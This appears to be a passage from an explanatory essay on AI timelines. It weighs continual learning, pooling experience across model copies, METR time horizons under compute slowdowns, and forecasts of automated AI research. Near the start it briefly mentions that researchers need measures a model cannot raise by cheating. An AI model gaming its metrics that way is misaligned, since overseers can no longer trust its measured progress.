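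Responding to the essay, Cindy Wu argued that most of the work lies in deciding what to measure. Researchers have to turn a vague aim into a number that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel thinks they already have good numbers, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also commissioned a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did, and the gains from data came mainly from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so an AI that does their work should also be able to do both.

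Learning on the job is a harder case. A laboratory can easily define a measure, such as the number of corrections a model needs before it stops repeating a mistake. But directly testing how a model performs after six months in an accounts office takes six months. The laboratory could replay old records in a few hours, but the manager in the records can't respond to what the new model does. It could also simulate the office, but Rich Sutton would distrust the simulation. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the two men's "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, automated researchers would often have to wait for results just as people do.

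Nathan Lambert, the Allen Institute researcher who considers continual learning a distraction, also doubts there will be a sudden leap. He fully expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large groups of chips within a few years. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) argues that this will make experiments much easier, leaving good ideas scarcer than good execution, but won't dramatically change the nature of the models.

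The forecast depends heavily on how much research accelerates. Suppose that at the end of 2026, human-level learning is five to ten years away at the old pace of research. If research goes twice as fast, it arrives between mid-2029 and the end of 2031. With Kokotajlo's fivefold acceleration, it arrives between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. METR's finding is closer to the twofold case, and even that may be an overestimate, because finding a new way to learn is not a well-scoped task.

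Patel still says that today's models are worse than people at almost everything and that their inability to learn makes them less productive. But he now thinks AI research is narrow enough for AI to automate anyway, which is the order of events Greenblatt predicted in June 2025.

### Would partial learning be enough?

"Continual learning" can refer to two abilities that may arrive years apart. One is handling an extremely long context without losing track of it, so that a model remembers everything people in the office have told it. The other is becoming skilled at a specific job, including the parts its developers didn't prepare it for. Applying the rule about the charity's invoices requires only the first ability. Telling macrophages from their lookalikes on one laboratory's slides probably requires the second, as does knowing which clip a podcast's audience will enjoy.

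Long contexts look much closer than job-specific skill, because developers are already extending and improving them. Becoming skilled at a particular job may require reinforcement learning on its obscure tasks, and people or AI systems would have to create the practice material. A company could therefore release a product in 2027 and reasonably call it continual learning, yet make almost no progress on job-specific skill. Its revenue might rise only modestly, because even a model that excelled at every standard task might still lack the local knowledge needed in each new office.

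Patel expects progress on continual learning to resemble the history of in-context learning. In 2020 GPT-3 showed that a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and developers have improved that ability ever since, with no clear point at which they solved it. Some of the spread in the forecasts comes from different definitions of "solved". Douglas's "satisfying" solution and Patel's human-level one could arrive five years apart even if the two men agreed about everything that happened in between.

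How much a long context helps also depends on the job. It might be nearly enough to do the work of a payroll clerk whose company writes down its rules, but quite inadequate for video editing. AI research is probably closer to payroll, since most of it leaves a record in code and experiment logs. If so, long contexts could help automate AI research, and automated research could then look for ways to achieve fuller continual learning.

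### Can many copies make up for slow learners?

An AI company could combine what all the copies of its model learn on the job, whereas most of what a person learns at work stays with that person. Patel and Kokotajlo both expect this pooling to matter enormously. Patel credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with one version of the idea, in which specialised agents do different jobs and the developer trains a central model on their combined experience in batches.

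Kokotajlo suggested that tens of thousands of copies of an AI could together learn a skill sooner than a person, even if they needed a thousand times as much experience. With 10,000 copies, each would need to contribute only a tenth of the experience one person needs, so together they could learn in about 18 days what takes a new employee six months.

The same arithmetic gives a worse result for local knowledge. If only three copies work with one laboratory's slides, they need 500 years of experience between them (a thousand times six months), or about 167 years each. For such work, the copies need to learn faster or carry over more from other jobs.

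Even for common skills, Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each teach the central model a great deal, and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would often see something important that the others had missed. If every tenfold increase in copies halved the number of mistakes, going from a thousand copies to a million would leave an eighth of them, a large improvement but not an explosion. How quickly the returns fall depends on how many rare situations a job contains, and a consultant who meets a new industry every quarter may run into many.

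Pooling could also give one company a permanent lead, because the model with the most users would learn fastest and attract more users. Patel doubts this because he expects rivals to work out how the first version was done, copy it and improve it slightly, as they have with earlier advances. He notes that people expected both user engagement and synthetic data to give one company a runaway lead, and neither did.

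### What would a slowdown in compute do?

All these arguments assume that models keep improving in the meantime. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what would happen to METR's time horizons if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve only as fast as the compute available for experiments allows. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. Together these assumptions give a simple rule:

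future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too, which delays distant goals more than near ones. For example, if the horizon doubles every seven months for four years (seven doublings) and every fourteen months after that, a goal eight doublings away is reached seven months late, and one twelve doublings away almost three years late.

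Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month by 2033, instead of by 2029 as the simple trend suggests. It would reach 80 per cent success on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. If extra compute gives diminishing returns, the delay in reaching 50 per cent success even on week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven.

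They tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developer built models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so differences in the horizon within a family should come mostly from compute. A single straight line relating the logarithms of compute and horizon fitted quite well, with some levelling off among the largest models. They don't consider two families decisive evidence.

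In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, a talk on the same analysis, Becker (2025) suggested that money might run short before electricity, since even the largest companies and states can't increase their spending forever. When an audience member asked about a new design that needed less compute, Becker agreed that another advance like the Transformer, or AI that improved AI by itself, could make horizons grow faster than the rule predicts.

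Horizons have since grown faster than the rule predicts. METR estimated in January 2026 that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Under the rule, compute would have had to grow more than twice as fast as before, and there is little sign that training compute did. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. At four months, the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 would reach a working month of 167 hours around May 2027, so the 2029 date was probably too late even without a slowdown. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data with different statistical models and questions how useful the horizons are as a measure of ability.

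The rule also excludes the acceleration that Kokotajlo expects, because it treats compute rather than research labour as the limit on new algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent. But they assumed that research staff would keep growing at the past rate, and AI systems that do research cheaply would make the research workforce grow faster. Whitfill has since worked on this question directly. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists him among the four people who wrote METR's assessment of Anthropic.

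Time horizons also don't measure learning on the job, so even an AI that could complete month-long tasks might not be able to replace an employee.

### Three scenarios

To see how much depends on the missing method, consider when a model might first be able to learn an ordinary office job about as well as a good new employee. The dates below count from the end of 2026 and don't include the extra time companies would need to reorganise around such a model.

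In the first scenario, better handling of context is enough. A year of text and thought comes to about 35 million tokens, 35 times what a one-million-token context window holds. Context windows would reach that size in just over a year if they grew thirtyfold a year, as they once did, or in 2.2 years if they grew fivefold a year. Developers may need up to another year to train models to use that much context well, which gives a forecast of 2028 to 2030.

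In the second case, researchers need a new method but can run it on existing hardware, so the date depends almost entirely on research. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Transformer, thinks the field is three to five big papers away. Patel's estimate of five to ten years would put the method's arrival between 2031 and 2036 at the old pace of research, or as early as the end of 2027 if research becomes five times faster.

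In the third scenario, the new method needs a thousand times more training compute than today's largest models. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach that level in early 2031. If it grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030 and then only as fast as chips improve, it will reach it in 2039. If spending stopped growing now, it would reach it in 2044. Researchers can look for the method while compute grows, so the search adds delay only if it takes longer than the hardware build-up.

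| Scenario | Early case | Late case | What mainly decides the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better context handling is enough | 2028 | 2030 | Whether models use long records well |
| New method, existing hardware | End of 2027 | 2036 | How much AI speeds up research |
| New method, a thousand times more compute | 2031 | 2039 | How long investment keeps growing |

Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence in 2027 fits only the earliest of these cases. Patel's date of 2030 fits the first two scenarios, and Erdil's date of 2040 is close to the slow end of the third. A compute slowdown would hardly affect the second scenario, because the hardware already exists. It could delay the first a little if companies couldn't afford the chips to serve long contexts to everyone.

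The situational awareness gap could push all of these dates back, including the most optimistic. At Becker's talk, an audience member recalled that LinkedIn had about 5,000 data tables with "impressions" in their names. An analyst counting page impressions must first find out which table to trust. Another table had a field called "time_started" that at first held a date, later only a month, and then the number of seconds since something had finished. A model with every table in its context window wouldn't know when the meaning changed unless it found the old queries of an analyst who did. Someone proposed spending a day writing such facts into a file for the agent, but a company with thousands of undocumented tables would need many such days in any of these scenarios.

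### How do these dates compare with wider forecasts?

Surveys and prediction sites generally give later dates, but they ask about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave a median of 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a model that learned payroll as well as a new clerk would fall far short. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

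In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first milestone requires passing a set of tests that include an old video game and a school mathematics exam. The second includes a long conversation test and assembling a model car, so a system could replace every accountant and still fail because it lacked the dexterity to build the car. Neither milestone requires an AI to improve at a job over six months of doing it.

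The institute's forecast of 2050 and Metaculus's of 2028 can therefore both be reasonable. Patel's 2032 bet is more relevant to replacing knowledge workers than any of these figures, because it is about an AI that learns a job as a person does. However, he has since become much more optimistic.

### Why would progress be slow and then very fast?

In June 2025 Patel was sceptical about the next few years but expected enormous change afterwards. He saw no obvious way to build continuous learning into existing models, but noted that GPT-1 had appeared only seven years before. Another seven years seemed to him long enough to find one.

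He also expected the chance of a breakthrough to fall after 2030, and summed up the timing of AGI as "this decade or bust". Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he didn't think chips, power or the world economy could support that growth into the next decade. Later progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones.

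A single median date doesn't show this pattern. Suppose that the chance of success is 12 per cent in each year from 2026 to 2030, and 3 per cent a year after that. These illustrative numbers put the median in 2032, the year of Patel's bet. The chance of success by the end of 2030 would be 47 per cent, and the chance that it still hadn't happened by the end of 2040 would be 39 per cent. Someone who planned for 2032 would probably be several years too early or too late.

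Patel expected rapid change after the breakthrough because an AI that learned at work could combine its experience across every job at once. It might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in contrast to one inside a laboratory. Greenblatt thought the forecast reasonable, but noted that the change would be slower if such learning took a lot of compute. In December 2025 Patel softened his forecast, reasoning that if continual learning arrives in stages and rivals copy each advance, no single model gets a sudden and decisive advantage.

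In his November 2026 version, the explosion again happens inside the laboratory. Automated AI researchers would make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. At the start of that year the models could still be poor employees, unable to remember what an editor likes, but by the end they would be about as generally capable as people. An employer who judged AI only by how well it did the job would see slow improvement until shortly before the models could do the whole job.
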